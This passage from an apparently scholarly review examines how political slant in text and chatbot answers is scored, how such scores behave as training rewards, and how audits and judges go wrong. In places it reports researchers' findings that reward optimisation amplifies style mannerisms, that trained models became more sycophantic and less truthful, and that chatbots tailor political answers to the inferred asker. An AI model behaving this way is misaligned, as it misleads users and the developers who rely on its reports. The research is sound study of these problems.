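Ikram and Haig's real data consist of 255,446 comments, on which they have not yet run the invariance tests. Two classifiers trained on the same labels agreed on 88.1% of the comments, so the choice of classifier changes the results even on the same text. Ikram and Haig also cite mixed evidence from other studies on whether measurements are comparable across platforms. Members of Congress looked more ideologically extreme on Facebook than on Twitter, judging by the news sites they shared. But six of eight models trained on Facebook posts matched people's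 self-reports about equally well on the same people's text messages.

To put platforms on one scale, Ikram and Haig assume that people on each platform feel the same about an event on average. That is a strong assumption about British budgets and would be plainly false for r/Conservative and r/democrats, so the protocol would need to change before anyone used it for ideology. Posts by the same people on two platforms would be a better way to link the two scales, though people may choose to say different things to different audiences.

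In *Quantifying Political Partisanship for Cross-Platform Analyses* (July 2026), Ameen and Healey tried to build a measure that was comparable across platforms from the start. They collected about 1.3 million posts from Bluesky, whose users lean left, and Truth Social, whose users lean right. A language model turned each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and they sorted the posts into 36 clusters. They labelled clusters left or right by the AllSides ratings of the news outlets cited in them, then paired left-wing clusters with right-wing ones that had similar content. Averaging the differences within four such pairs gave a left–right direction, and each post was scored by its position along that direction.

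For posts that linked to rated outlets, the scores' correlation with the outlets' ratings was 0.365 on Bluesky and Truth Social together and 0.193 on 848,081 posts from X, which were not used to build the measure. None of the 630 possible directions between two single clusters gave a higher correlation on Bluesky and Truth Social, and very few did on X.

The smaller correlation, from X, is the better evidence because all of those posts came from one platform, so platform style can't explain it. The 0.365 correlation comes from Bluesky, where users mostly cited left-wing outlets, and Truth Social, where they mostly cited right-wing ones. By the averages that Ameen and Healey report, a score based only on the platform would correlate with the cited outlets' ratings at about 0.8, so a measure could reach 0.365 by weakly detecting platform style. The direction from left to right does seem to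 carry over to X, although the scores there account for only about 4% of the variation in the outlets' ratings. Neither correlation tests whether the loadings or intercepts match.

Ameen and Healey also report that Bluesky posts mentioning Joe Biden moved to the right during the summer of 2024, which they attribute to fading enthusiasm for his candidacy. This shift suggests that the measure responds to more than the platform. But left-wing users who wanted a different candidate had not become more conservative, so the measure made the same kind of error about ideology as the scale that moved the Squad to the right for criticising Democratic leaders.

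### Chatbot prose

A chatbot's answer is harder to score than a post from another social network. It is usually longer than a comment, has no slang or spelling mistakes, and presents several views before any conclusion. Neither r/Conservative nor r/democrats contains much text like this, so the scorer has had few examples from which to learn which parts of it are political.

*Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* offers a little direct evidence, because two of its ten datasets contain statements that GPT-4 wrote to represent political positions. The large DeBERTa model was tested on each dataset after training without it. It scored 96.2 on 3,200 left-wing or right-wing statements averaging 62 words, but only 46.0 on 612 statements that averaged 11 words and also included centrist ones. Machine-written text is therefore not always hard to classify, but a high score on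 one set is weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

An existing classifier trained on the articles of Baly and colleagues scored 75 on the longer statements and 15 on the shorter ones. A classifier that gives every text the same label would score about 17 on a balanced set with three labels. This one therefore probably put nearly all the short statements on one side or in the centre, which is the pattern a large shift in the intercept would produce.

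Even the score of 96.2 may not carry over to ordinary chatbot answers. GPT-4 wrote each statement to fit a label, so a classifier can succeed by recognising typical left-wing and right-wing talking points. An answer that describes both sides of the immigration debate contains talking points from each. The researchers also cut every text off after 256 tokens, reasoning that most writers make their politics clear early. If a chatbot spends three paragraphs on background and gives its recommendation in the fourth, the cut could remove the recommendation.

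A direct test would start with arguments at known positions, from far left to far right. Writers would turn each argument into a Reddit comment and a chatbot-style answer, and readers would confirm that both versions take the same position. The scorer's results would then give a separate loading and intercept for each format. None of these studies ran such a test. Its results would depend on the readers, who may find polished prose more moderate than a rude comment with the same demands.

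If only the intercept differed between Reddit posts and chatbot answers, the scorer could still rank one chatbot's answers from left to right, but its scores wouldn't show where those answers stood relative to Reddit posts. If the loading for chatbot answers were close to zero, even the ranking would mostly reflect length, phrasing and chance.

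## Using the score to train a language model

When a scorer is used to train a chatbot, its errors change what the chatbot writes, whereas in an audit they only make some of the measurements wrong. The chatbot learns to produce more of whatever scored well, including text that scored well by mistake. Suppose the forum scorer rates 99 of a chatbot's 100 answers correctly but places the last one 3 points too far right because it contains a phrase common in r/Conservative. An auditor's average would be off by only 0.03, but a developer who trained the chatbot on its highest-scoring answer could be training it on the misrated one.

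### How training changes the odds

Developers usually limit how far training can move a policy. The standard penalty, which Ziegler and colleagues used, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, a measure of how much the policy's probabilities have changed. The policy then maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence

where a larger β keeps it closer to the starting model. For any given question, the best possible policy is

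new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. To see why, we can rewrite the objective as β log Z minus β times the policy's KL divergence from this new distribution. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the policy does best by matching the new distribution exactly. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows which answers it favours.

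When we divide by Z, the points that every answer to a question receives for its topic cancel, but score differences caused by the answers' style remain.

Suppose the reward is c + 0.5z, where c is the answer's ideology and z is 1 if the answer opens with a rhetorical question and 0 if it doesn't. Before training, 10% of the chatbot's answers open this way. All its answers take the same political position, so c doesn't affect their relative probabilities. With β at 0.25, training multiplies the odds of a rhetorical question by exp(0.5 / 0.25), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.11 to 0.82, which is a probability of 45%. The average score rises by 0.18, though the answers still take the same political position.

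| β | Multiplier for the mannerism | Share of answers with it after training | Rise in the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 15% | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 45% | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 94% | 0.42 |

Most chatbots vary at least a little in the positions they take, so training would usually change both ideology and style. If the two parts of the score are independent and normally distributed among the chatbot's answers, training raises the average of each part by its variance divided by β. For a chatbot that already gives balanced answers, the ideology part might have a standard deviation of only 0.1 and the style part one of 0.5. With β at 0.25, training would raise the ideology part by 0.04 and the style part by 1.0, so about 96% of the improvement in the score would come from style.

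This can happen even if the scorer measures mostly ideology on Reddit, where posts differ a great deal in their politics, because training depends on how much each part of the score varies among the policy's own answers. A developer can improve training without changing the scorer by collecting candidate answers that differ more in their politics and less in their style. PoliTune's pairs, in which one model wrote both answers, partly achieve this.

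### Why the same scorer cannot certify the result

After training, the developer will want to know whether the chatbot has moved to the right. They can't tell from the scorer's average. Under the formula, training always raises the average reward unless all the answers to a question have the same score, so a higher average shows only that the optimisation worked.

Earlier validation doesn't solve the problem, even if readers agreed with the scorer, because only 10% of the old chatbot's answers opened with a rhetorical question and nearly half of the new ones do. A second scorer trained on the same two forums would probably make the same mistake, a risk also present in Liu and colleagues' automatic evaluation of GPT-2. A better check is a measure with different errors, such as ratings by readers who don't know which version of the chatbot wrote each answer.

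### A better predictor and a worse reward

Developers also have to choose a scorer before training begins, and comparing candidates by held-out accuracy can lead them to the wrong one. Scott and Roberts (2026) found such a case in *KARMA*. They used about 400,000 Reddit comments from 14,000 subreddits and counted a comment as successful if its score was at least 40% of its parent comment's. One reward model predicted success from the conversation alone, with an AUC of 0.750. Another also received the subreddit's name and the time of posting, which raised the AUC to 0.772.

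Scott and Roberts then trained two small language models against each reward. The table gives the results for Falcon 1B. Higher is better for humour, and lower is better for the other measures.

| Falcon 1B | Before training | Reward from conversation only | Reward with subreddit and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising humour | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.491 |
| Stereotyping | −0.133 | −0.239 | −0.226 |
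| Toxicity | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.100 |
| Agreeing with users regardless of the facts | 0.482 | 0.383 | 0.593 |

The better predictor produced a worse model on every measure. Scott and Roberts attribute this to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on clues that work only in its training data. The subreddit and the hour help predict votes, but they don't help identify which reply suits a conversation elsewhere. With the other model, Pythia 1B, the reward with extra information did worse on humour and stereotyping but better on the other two measures. The main finding therefore depends heavily on one small model.

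KARMA is still a useful warning about forum scorers. If a developer gains two points of accuracy by adding features that identify a forum's habits, training a chatbot with the score may spread those habits through its answers. KARMA doesn't show how serious this would be for ideology, because its target was other users' approval and Scott and Roberts did not test for political bias.

They also report that factuality fell. When they trained six models on ordinary chatbot conversations with the conversation-only reward, all six did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. In the abstract, they extend this finding to all conditions, but only three of the six models got worse when trained on Reddit conversations. The other three, all Pythia models, improved, two of them by a wide margin. On a test of general knowledge, all six lost some accuracy in both settings,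 but at most three percentage points.

Scott and Roberts conclude that the reward itself favours popularity over accuracy, since the decline occurred even in models that never trained on Reddit text. This is plausible, because a confident falsehood can attract many upvotes. But they did not train a model against an unrelated reward for comparison, so some of the decline could come from the training procedure.

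### Rewards with a written definition

A developer can avoid community labels by writing down what the reward is supposed to favour. Gaebler and colleagues started from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its model Claude, a long description of how the model should behave. They turned it into a rubric of 329 criteria and used 89 of them, including the two for liberal and conservative argument. The steered reward for political questions is

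original reward + (β_lean / 2) × s × (conservative argument − liberal argument)

where s is the standard deviation of the original reward. The steering parameter β_lean is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty. When it is 1, an answer that scores one level higher on conservative argument and one level lower on liberal argument gains one standard deviation of reward. Gaebler and colleagues tried values from −3 to 3, along with infinite settings in which the two political criteria take priority over everything else.

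Gaebler and colleagues generated 2,000 questions on 25 topics, asking, for example, what the model thinks about stricter gun control. They used 1,000 questions from 18 topics for training and reserved the other seven topics, including abortion, guns and climate, for testing. A separate model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then judged whether liberal or conservative Americans would view each new answer more favourably, on a scale from −3 (liberal) to +3 (conservative). The paper plots the average shifts but doesn't list them. The trained versions of Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of the range that existing chatbots covered on the same questions.

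The rubric is probably only part of the reason the training worked. To create candidate answers, Gaebler and colleagues asked for combinations such as a modest argument for the left and a strong one for the right, in about 120 to 160 words, without headings or the words "left" and "right". The candidates therefore differed a lot in argument but little in length or format, so the reward had few differences in style to amplify. A forum scorer might also have done fairly well with these candidates. The training answers also came from a fixed set, so the policy could not search for new text that the judge would score wrongly. It could do so under reinforcement learning, which Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge they did not test.

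Gaebler and colleagues also varied the reward for helpfulness, and found that raising it moved some models to the left. The effect was strongest for Gemma when the reward also strongly favoured conservative argument. They point out that political content and judgments about harm overlap, so some interaction is to be expected. Competition between the criteria could also explain part of the shift. The model is trained on the answer with the highest total reward, so a larger weight on helpfulness reduces the influence of the political criteria. A model that those criteria had pushed far to the right would then move back towards its starting point.

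### Training for balance

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* aims for equal treatment of the two political sides. The researchers paired topics that play similar roles in political debate, such as socialism and capitalism, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and gave a model the same request about both. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a sweeping critique of Christianity but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and wrote a more qualified critique instead. Neither answer looks especially political until the two are compared.

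For training, the researchers generated a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic to anchor the judge's left–right scale. The balance reward is highest at the midpoint, which a model could reach by saying nothing of substance. The researchers therefore multiply the balance reward by a second reward, which is zero for broken answers, small for noncommittal ones and large for helpful ones. The training also includes separate prompts where only direct, substantive answers earn a reward.

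After training on about 1,000 prompts, Qwen3-14B improved from 20.9% to 61.5% on sentiment consistency, which measures whether the model uses similar rhetoric for both topics in a pair. It improved from 51.6% to 95.1% on helpfulness consistency. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the other models tested, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. Helpfulness consistency averages the helpfulness of individual answers, so despite its name, it doesn't directly compare the two sides. On a benchmark from other researchers that does compare them, the trained model improved from 82% to 98%.

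The meaning of "balanced" depends on the anchors. If the left anchor for a topic is at −3 on some true scale and the right anchor is at +1, the midpoint is −1, and training rewards mildly left-wing answers most. The researchers acknowledge this risk and audited anchors from several models before choosing a source, but they did not test anchors written by people.

### The judge behind the rubric

A rubric limits which confounds a reward can learn. Gaebler and colleagues tested this with gender bias by changing some of the preference labels for job recommendations to match stereotypes. As the share of changed labels grew, language models trained with ordinary reward models recommended more stereotypical jobs. Those trained with the rubric changed little, because it had a criterion for treating men and women differently but none for which jobs should go to men and which to women. A reward based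 on a political rubric with no criterion for slang would similarly have trouble learning to reward slang, unless slang affected the judge's scores on other criteria.

The judge can still misapply its criteria. If it mistakes formal prose for a well-developed argument, the policy will learn to write formal prose. Even random errors cause problems when the highest-scoring answer is selected. Gaebler and colleagues found that some sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, remained even under a very large penalty. They attribute this partly to the judge grading some sycophantic answers too leniently, and suggest averaging several gradings to reduce this kind of error.

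Using a different judge for evaluation than for training helps, and both studies did. In the consistency study, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the training answers and GPT-5.5 judged the final ones. However, both judges used the same list of 38 manipulation techniques, so changing judges could reveal one model's quirks but not a flaw in the list.

A rubric moves much of the validity problem to the judge, where critics can study it more easily by checking the judge's scores against the written criteria.

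### Country music and political answers

So far, style and ideology have been separate parts of the reward, but Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, give a reason to doubt that training keeps them separate. They wrote 100 questions about music, such as a request for a song for a long drive, and two sets of answers. The right-coded answers came from a conservative, working-class American character who prefers country. The left-coded answers suited a progressive who listens mainly to pop, indie and hip-hop. They trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on each set.

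The two copies moved in opposite directions on political issues that the music data did not cover. The right-coded copy also became more extreme, and its average extremity on 85 prompts designed to draw out hard-right views rose from 0.09 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. A copy trained on 200 dry, academic answers in favour of free-market economics reached only 0.28. When Graham and colleagues asked open questions inviting opinions about various groups of people, 51% of the right-coded music copy's answers contained extreme content, compared with none before training.

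Country music is a confound in measuring ideology, since recommending a song takes no position on taxes or abortion. But in GPT-4.1, the music and the politics seem to belong to one cluster, so that training on one part brings in the rest. If so, a reward for country-music mannerisms could move the actual politics of the model being trained to the right, and rewarding the rhetorical questions in the earlier example might also change the chatbot's politics.

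These two readings are compatible, because one concerns what a text says and the other concerns the effect of training on it. Together they make validation harder, because a chatbot's move to the right on an independent political test doesn't show that its reward measured ideology. A reward for musical taste might have had the same effect. Training may also change opinions the developer didn't intend to change. Someone who wants a chatbot to argue for lower taxes probably doesn't want it to volunteer hostile opinions about minorities.

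The evidence for a cluster that includes musical taste is weaker than the headline result suggests, because the right-coded answers conveyed a whole character as well as musical taste, and the model may have responded to the character. Another pair of datasets comes closer to isolating taste, with answers that expressed either disdain for everything but classical music or openness to all kinds. Copies trained on these datasets also moved in the expected directions overall, but with more exceptions. The classical copy, for example, gave more left-wing answers about the environment. Rewriting the answers in a chatbot's usual tone weakened the effect, so voice seems to matter as well as taste.

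Some of the associations may be little more than wordplay. Graham and colleagues asked their models 160 questions about physical directions, and those trained on right-wing data were more likely to turn right at a fork or stir clockwise. The effects also vary between models. The economics data moved GPT-4.1's answers on other topics by an average of 0.19 to the right, but Gemma 3's by only 0.04. All these experiments trained the model directly on example answers, so they don't show how large the same shifts would be if a reward model were used.

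Graham and colleagues also found a way to anticipate the problem without training the model. They put five training examples into its prompt and checked which way its answers to other questions moved. This usually predicted the direction of the shift after training but underestimated its size. A developer could run the same test with a forum scorer's highest-rated texts. Movement on unrelated topics would be a warning, though a lack of movement would not prove that training was safe.

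### Steering without a reward

Researchers can also push a model to the left or right by changing its internal state while it writes, without updating its weights. They first need to find a direction in that state that represents politics. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for one in three models with 7 billion parameters each. They prompted each model to write a statement by each of 552 US politicians and recorded the activity of its attention heads, the components that pass information between words. They then used this activity to predict the politicians' DW-NOMINATE scores, which are based on congressional votes. For politicians left out of the fitting, predictions from the best heads correlated with the real scores at about 0.85.

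When Kim and colleagues pushed the most predictive heads along these directions, the models' essays on nine issues shifted politically as intended. The correlation between the strength of the push and the slant of the essay was 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion and less well on free speech and trust in science. On gun control and climate change, a push to the left also made the essays longer, so the directions seem to represent length as well as politics. Stronger pushes than those in the main tests produced incoherent text.

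Because the prompts contained little besides politicians' names, the directions could represent the politicians' reputations as much as their positions. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) found that directions learned from the same voting scores transferred well to detecting political bias but less well to simulating how people vote. Zhang concludes that models store ideology in several partly separate structures. The steering also affected liberal and conservative outputs differently, so steering by the same amount toward each side may not have equal effects.

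Tam's direction, learned from lawmakers' tweets, failed in other ways. Some completions contradicted the steering. When Tam steered Llama to the right on repealing Obamacare, the model cited medical charities that opposed repeal. Its "nightmare for taxpayers" answer on Medicare for All named a real Republican congressman, Mo Brooks, and included a quotation that the model had apparently invented. Removing the direction did not guarantee neutrality, since the model then called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care".

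*The Neutral Mask* used such a direction to score the internal state of Llama's assistant version on 84 prompts. The average partisan score was 0.169, further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet, at 0.080. Yet the answers were balanced summaries of several views. A constant that reflects where congressional tweets fall on the scale accounted for 0.114 of the 0.169. The largest contribution from any single feature (a recurring pattern in the model's internal state) was about 0.03. The tweets that activated this feature most covered many subjects but shared a formal style with numbered points, and 18 of the top 20 came from Republicans. The assistant writes in much the same style, which may be why the feature raised its score. This interpretation depends on one person's reading of the tweets and on a single model, and the feature accounts for only about a fifth of the score.

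The same study steered both the assistant and the raw model it came from. Adding a feature's direction to the internal state changes the partisan score by a fixed amount, whatever the model then writes. Adding the direction of a feature for anti-Biden rhetoric raised both models' scores by 1.46. The raw model then called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the assistant described what they were designed to do.

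## Using the score to audit a language model

Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 of a chatbot's answers to political questions, runs them through the forum scorer and gets an average of 0.4. Before saying that the chatbot leans right, the auditor has to know what a neutral answer would score and whether the scorer's mistakes cancel out in the average.

### What a neutral answer would score

A reward model trained on pairs of answers to the same question has no common zero across questions, because its loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in each pair. If we added 5 to its score for every answer about immigration and subtracted 5 for every answer about healthcare, it would fit its training data equally well. An average score over both subjects therefore depends partly on arbitrary constants.

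The forum classifier's zero is less arbitrary, but it moves with the mix of training posts. For an ideal classifier,

r(a) = log [P(a | r/Conservative) / P(a | r/democrats)] + log (N_C / N_D)

where N_C and N_D are the numbers of training posts from r/Conservative and r/democrats. Suppose the immigration answer got its 1.2 from a classifier that saw equal numbers. With three times as many posts from r/Conservative, the same answer would score 2.3. With three times as many from r/democrats, it would score 0.1. Equal numbers remove this effect, but a score of 0 then means only that the text is equally probable in either forum. If one forum is further from the political centre than the other, that point isn't the centre.

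Prompted judges can score a balanced text away from the midpoint defined in their instructions. *PoliticsBench* (2026) gave three judges a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced text to score, with positive numbers meaning left. The average scores were 50.1 for the left-leaning text, −62.3 for the right-leaning text and 15.5 for the balanced text. The judges gave the balanced text similar scores (the standard deviation was 1.6), so random error doesn't explain the offset. But with only one balanced text, we can't tell whether the judges lean left or the text does. An auditor who subtracted 15.5 from every score would be assuming that the text was neutral.

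Some political scientists would drop the idea of a neutral point. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, argue that neither neutrality nor "bias", meaning distance from neutrality, is well defined. They asked 43 language models to vote on bills, decide Supreme Court cases and answer survey questions, then compared the results with those of real legislators, justices and voters. With this method, researchers can find that a model votes like a moderate senator, for example, without defining a neutral point.

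Aldahoul and colleagues also found that a moderate overall position often came from strongly partisan positions that cancelled out. A model could be more liberal than strong Democrats on one topic and more conservative than strong Republicans on another. An average near neutral, wherever the neutral point is set, therefore doesn't show that the individual answers are moderate.

### Errors that don't cancel

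Auditors often report the share of answers that lean right instead of an average score. Call the true share p. Sensitivity is the proportion of right-leaning answers that the scorer flags, and specificity is the proportion of all other answers that it correctly leaves unflagged. The scorer then flags

flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

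If the scorer flags 30% of a chatbot's answers as right-leaning, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8, the true share is 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17%. More than half of the flags are mistakes, because answers that don't lean right are much more common. If specificity is only 0.7 on chatbot prose, the true share is zero and every flag is a mistake. An auditor who measured specificity on Reddit posts would miss this, because without measurement invariance specificity may be different for chatbot answers.

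Comparing two chatbots helps only if the scorer makes mistakes at the same rates on both. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8 for each chatbot, a true difference of 10 percentage points shows up as 6, which is too small but in the right direction. If neither chatbot ever leans right, but specificity is 0.8 for one and 0.7 for the other because their prose styles differ, the scorer wrongly flags 20% of the first chatbot's answers as right-leaning and 30% of the second's. Error rates can also change when a company updates a chatbot and its writing becomes more formal, and auditors would then mistake the change in style for a political shift.

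### Correcting the total with human labels

The most reliable way to correct the score is to have people label a random sample of the chatbot's own answers, which avoids relying on an error rate from Reddit data. Suppose the scorer flags 30% of 100,000 answers as right-leaning, and readers label 600 chosen at random. The readers call 100 of these right-leaning. The scorer flagged 80 of those 100 and also 100 of the other 500, for a total of 180. That is 80 more than the readers found, or 13.3% of the sample. Subtracting 13.3 points from 30% gives a corrected estimate of 16.7% right-leaning answers.

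Naoki Egami and colleagues developed this idea in 2023 as design-based supervised learning. Each answer gets a corrected value,

corrected value = prediction + (R / π) × (human label − prediction)

where R is 1 if readers labelled the answer and 0 if they didn't, and π is the probability that the auditor would select it for labelling. The average of the corrected values is right on average however bad the predictions are, because the auditor controls the selection and knows π exactly.

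Good predictions still make the estimate more precise. The method uses the labelled answers to convert the scorer's output into the chance that a reader would call an answer right-leaning. In the example, a flag becomes 0.44 (80 out of 180) and no flag becomes 0.05 (20 out of 420). With the 600 labels alone, the 95% margin of error is about 3.0 percentage points. The plain subtraction gives 3.4, which is worse than ignoring the scorer. With the converted predictions, the margin falls to about 2.6, roughly what another 190 human labels would have achieved. This gain is useful but modest, and it would be larger with a more accurate scorer.

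The answers that readers check have to be chosen at random, with known probabilities. If readers check only the answers that the scorer flagged, they won't find the ones it missed. The method treats the readers' labels as correct, so the corrected figure estimates how many answers these readers would call right-leaning. Shen and Rosé's crowdworkers often disagreed with each other, partly along political lines, so the choice of readers can change the result.

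### What audits of reward models found

An auditor can also avoid the zero problem by scoring matched pairs, because any constant that belongs to the topic cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Fulay and colleagues used this method to study general preference models with TwinViews, their collection of paired left-leaning and right-leaning statements. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote both statements in each pair and was instructed to keep them similar in style and length. The three published reward models they tested date from around 2023, so the results describe an older generation of models.

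The political lean that Fulay and colleagues found varied widely by topic. In a regression that combined the three models, left-leaning statements on climate change scored 1.37 points higher than right-leaning ones, but on taxation the right-leaning statements scored 0.13 points higher. Their own reward models, trained on true and false statements, also favoured the right on taxation, as well as on the death penalty.

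A reward model may score a left-leaning statement higher because it rewards left-wing politics, or because it rewards the statement's wording or apparent accuracy. Accuracy could plausibly explain higher scores on climate change, where the left-leaning statement may be closer to the science. The models trained on true statements also favoured the left on labour unions, but accuracy explains this less well because most arguments about unions concern values or disputed economics.

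Wording is harder to rule out as an explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo may have written more persuasively for one side, and Fulay and colleagues warn that text from a language model can carry that model's biases. To test whether style linked truth with left-wing politics, they trained a simple model on the same true and false statements, using only runs of up to three words as input. It leaned similarly to the larger models when trained on facts written by language models, but the other three datasets showed no clear relationship. Short phrases therefore don't explain most of the lean, but a model this simple couldn't have detected tone or the quality of an argument.

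Separating the explanations would require pairs that are only about values, with several people writing each side. If the lean disappeared when the writers changed, wording would be the likely cause. A forum scorer never learned to reward accuracy, so accuracy is a less likely explanation for its lean, but differences in wording would affect it more.

Elle used survey questions instead of pairs. Each of seven reward models scored every answer option to a question, and a softmax turned the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

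share of option c = exp(r(q, c)) / sum of exp(r(q, k)) over all options k

Applying a softmax to the scores of a question's options removes any constant that the question adds to all of them, but the resulting shares still depend on how far apart the model spaces its scores. Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 give shares of 73% and 27%. If another model ranks the options the same way but spaces its scores half as far apart, the shares are 62% and 38%.

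Elle then measured how closely these shares matched the answers of different groups of people. The overall match depended mostly on the model. On one dataset, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models, where 1 is a perfect match. The order of the groups, from best to worst matched, was more stable across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

The method may produce part of that stable order. A model that barely distinguishes two options, giving each about 50%, will look close to a group that splits 55 to 45 and far from one that splits 95 to 5, whichever option the second group prefers. People with strong ideologies tend to agree with one another, so a model with closely spaced scores would match them badly even if it had no political leaning. Elle found that groups with more extreme ideologies were among the worst matched. We would want to check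 whether the rankings hold when the scores are stretched or compressed before treating them as evidence of whose opinions the models favour.

### Judges that agree with each other

Many recent audits use prompted judges rather than reward models, and they usually report how well the judges agree. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) used scripted users to hold 7,500 conversations with six chatbots. Two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored the chatbots' positions on scales from 0 to 10. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.923 across 16,076 answers.

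On gun control, however, the correlation was only 0.400. The judges were at least three points apart on 507 of 2,323 gun-control answers, or 22%, compared with about 2% on all other topics. This was hard to see in the overall correlation because it pooled topics with very different average scores. Nearly every answer about climate change or Nazism scored close to 10, for example, and judges' scores can correlate well if they agree on such broad differences. The disagreement also affected the finding that the chatbot Grok seemed to adjust its gun-control answers to what users had said about abortion. This effect was no longer statistically significant when Timoneda used Claude's scores alone.

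The judges also failed because they saw each answer without the question. When users pressed for a straight answer on whether Nazism was evil, most chatbots answered only "Yes". One judge often gave this a 5 and the other a 0, although in context it deserved a 10. Timoneda corrected such answers with a fixed rule. A forum scorer would have the same problem if it read only the answer.

Agreement with human coding was lower. Timoneda compared the judges' scores with hand codes for 700 answers about abortion from a pilot study. The judges treated most of the answers as refusals. On the 145 they scored, their scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the hand codes. All the answers came from one chatbot, and one person coded them.

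*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used three judges to study how chatbots respond to users' politics. The judges ranked the chatbots' ordinary leanings almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.91. They agreed less about how far answers moved, which the study set out to measure. When users gave both an identity and an opinion, correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.38 to 0.76.

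Judges can agree with each other more than they agree with people because they share mistakes. Suppose each judge's score is the sum of true ideology (variance 1), an error common to both judges (variance 1), and the judge's own random error (variance 0.2). The two judges will correlate with each other at 2 / 2.2, or 0.91, but each will correlate with true ideology at only 1 / √2.2, or 0.67. The first correlation measures reliability, and the second measures validity. A third judge with the same shared error would not reveal the problem.

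A better check is to change something that should not affect the score. *Poli-Bias* (2026), an audit of how chatbots treat rival countries in international conflicts, had its judges rescore some answers with the countries' names hidden. The scores changed only slightly, so the judges were probably not relying on their own views of the countries. An auditor of left–right ideology could likewise hide the names of parties and politicians.

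### Perceived slant and balanced approval

An auditor can use people's reactions as the measure itself, rather than as a check on a scorer. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall did this in 2025, when they asked people whether chatbots' answers favoured Democrats or Republicans. This method measures perceived slant and has a natural zero, an answer that readers say favours neither party, but that zero is specific to those readers and those two parties.

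Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, point out that an answer can have no slant and still please nobody, as when a chatbot refuses to discuss abortion. They define neutrality by approval instead, measuring each answer's average approval among people on each side of an issue. They first discard any answer if another gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. Of the answers that remain, the neutral one has the smallest gap in approval between the two sides.

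They tested the definition on 20 issues that depend on people's values, such as gun control and school vouchers. For each issue, they adapted ten questions from Reddit posts that ranged from neutral to strongly partisan. Each of 7,434 Americans gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model wrote it. The table gives average approval from 0 to 1 for some of the answers. The last column shows how often each kind of answer counted as the neutral one.

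| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Neutral on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% of issues |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

Grok's default answers show why the definition has two parts. Liberals and conservatives approved of them almost equally on average, but on nearly every issue, some other answer raised one side's approval without lowering the other's. Approval also differed on some issues, with liberals liking Grok's answers more on abortion and conservatives liking them more on deportation.

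Approval is not the same as ideology, though. Stray and colleagues also asked participants whether each answer was biased, fair, a good summary and inclusive of their view. The ratings all correlated strongly, which they take as evidence of a stable underlying attitude. The correlation also means that ratings of bias were hard to separate from whether people liked the answer, which is a problem of discriminant validity. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 percentage points lower for the two-sided answer than for one that took their side. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people objecting to any inclusion of the other side, in which case low approval does not show that the answer is slanted.

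Even so, these ratings would be a good test of whether the Reddit forum scorer works on chatbots, and I know of no simpler one. They cover 1,600 real chatbot answers. If the scorer measures slant, answers with higher scores should get more approval from conservatives than from liberals on the same issue. Only about 19 people rated each answer, so the comparison would have to average each model's ten answers on an issue.

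### The auditor's apparent politics

Even a perfect scorer would give different results to different auditors, because chatbots adjust their answers to the person asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) compared six models' answers to Pew survey questions with those of real Democrats and Republicans. On the 500 questions that most divided the parties, the models were closer to Democrats 70–77% of the time. This fell to 14–43% when the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", and rose to 85–93% when the asker identified as a progressive Democrat.

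Törnberg and Schimmel's main measure is the distance between the models' answers and people's. By that measure, the models moved about eight times as far to the right for the Republican as to the left for the Democrat. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models already assume a left-leaning audience when nobody gives an identity. The models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time when asked who was probably asking the questions, and they chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time when asked which one that person wanted to hear.

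This evidence is only suggestive, because a model's account of its audience may not reflect what drives its answers, and models that already lean left have less room to move further left. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the models' ordinary answers lean left on these questions, but their results count against treating that lean as fixed across conversations.

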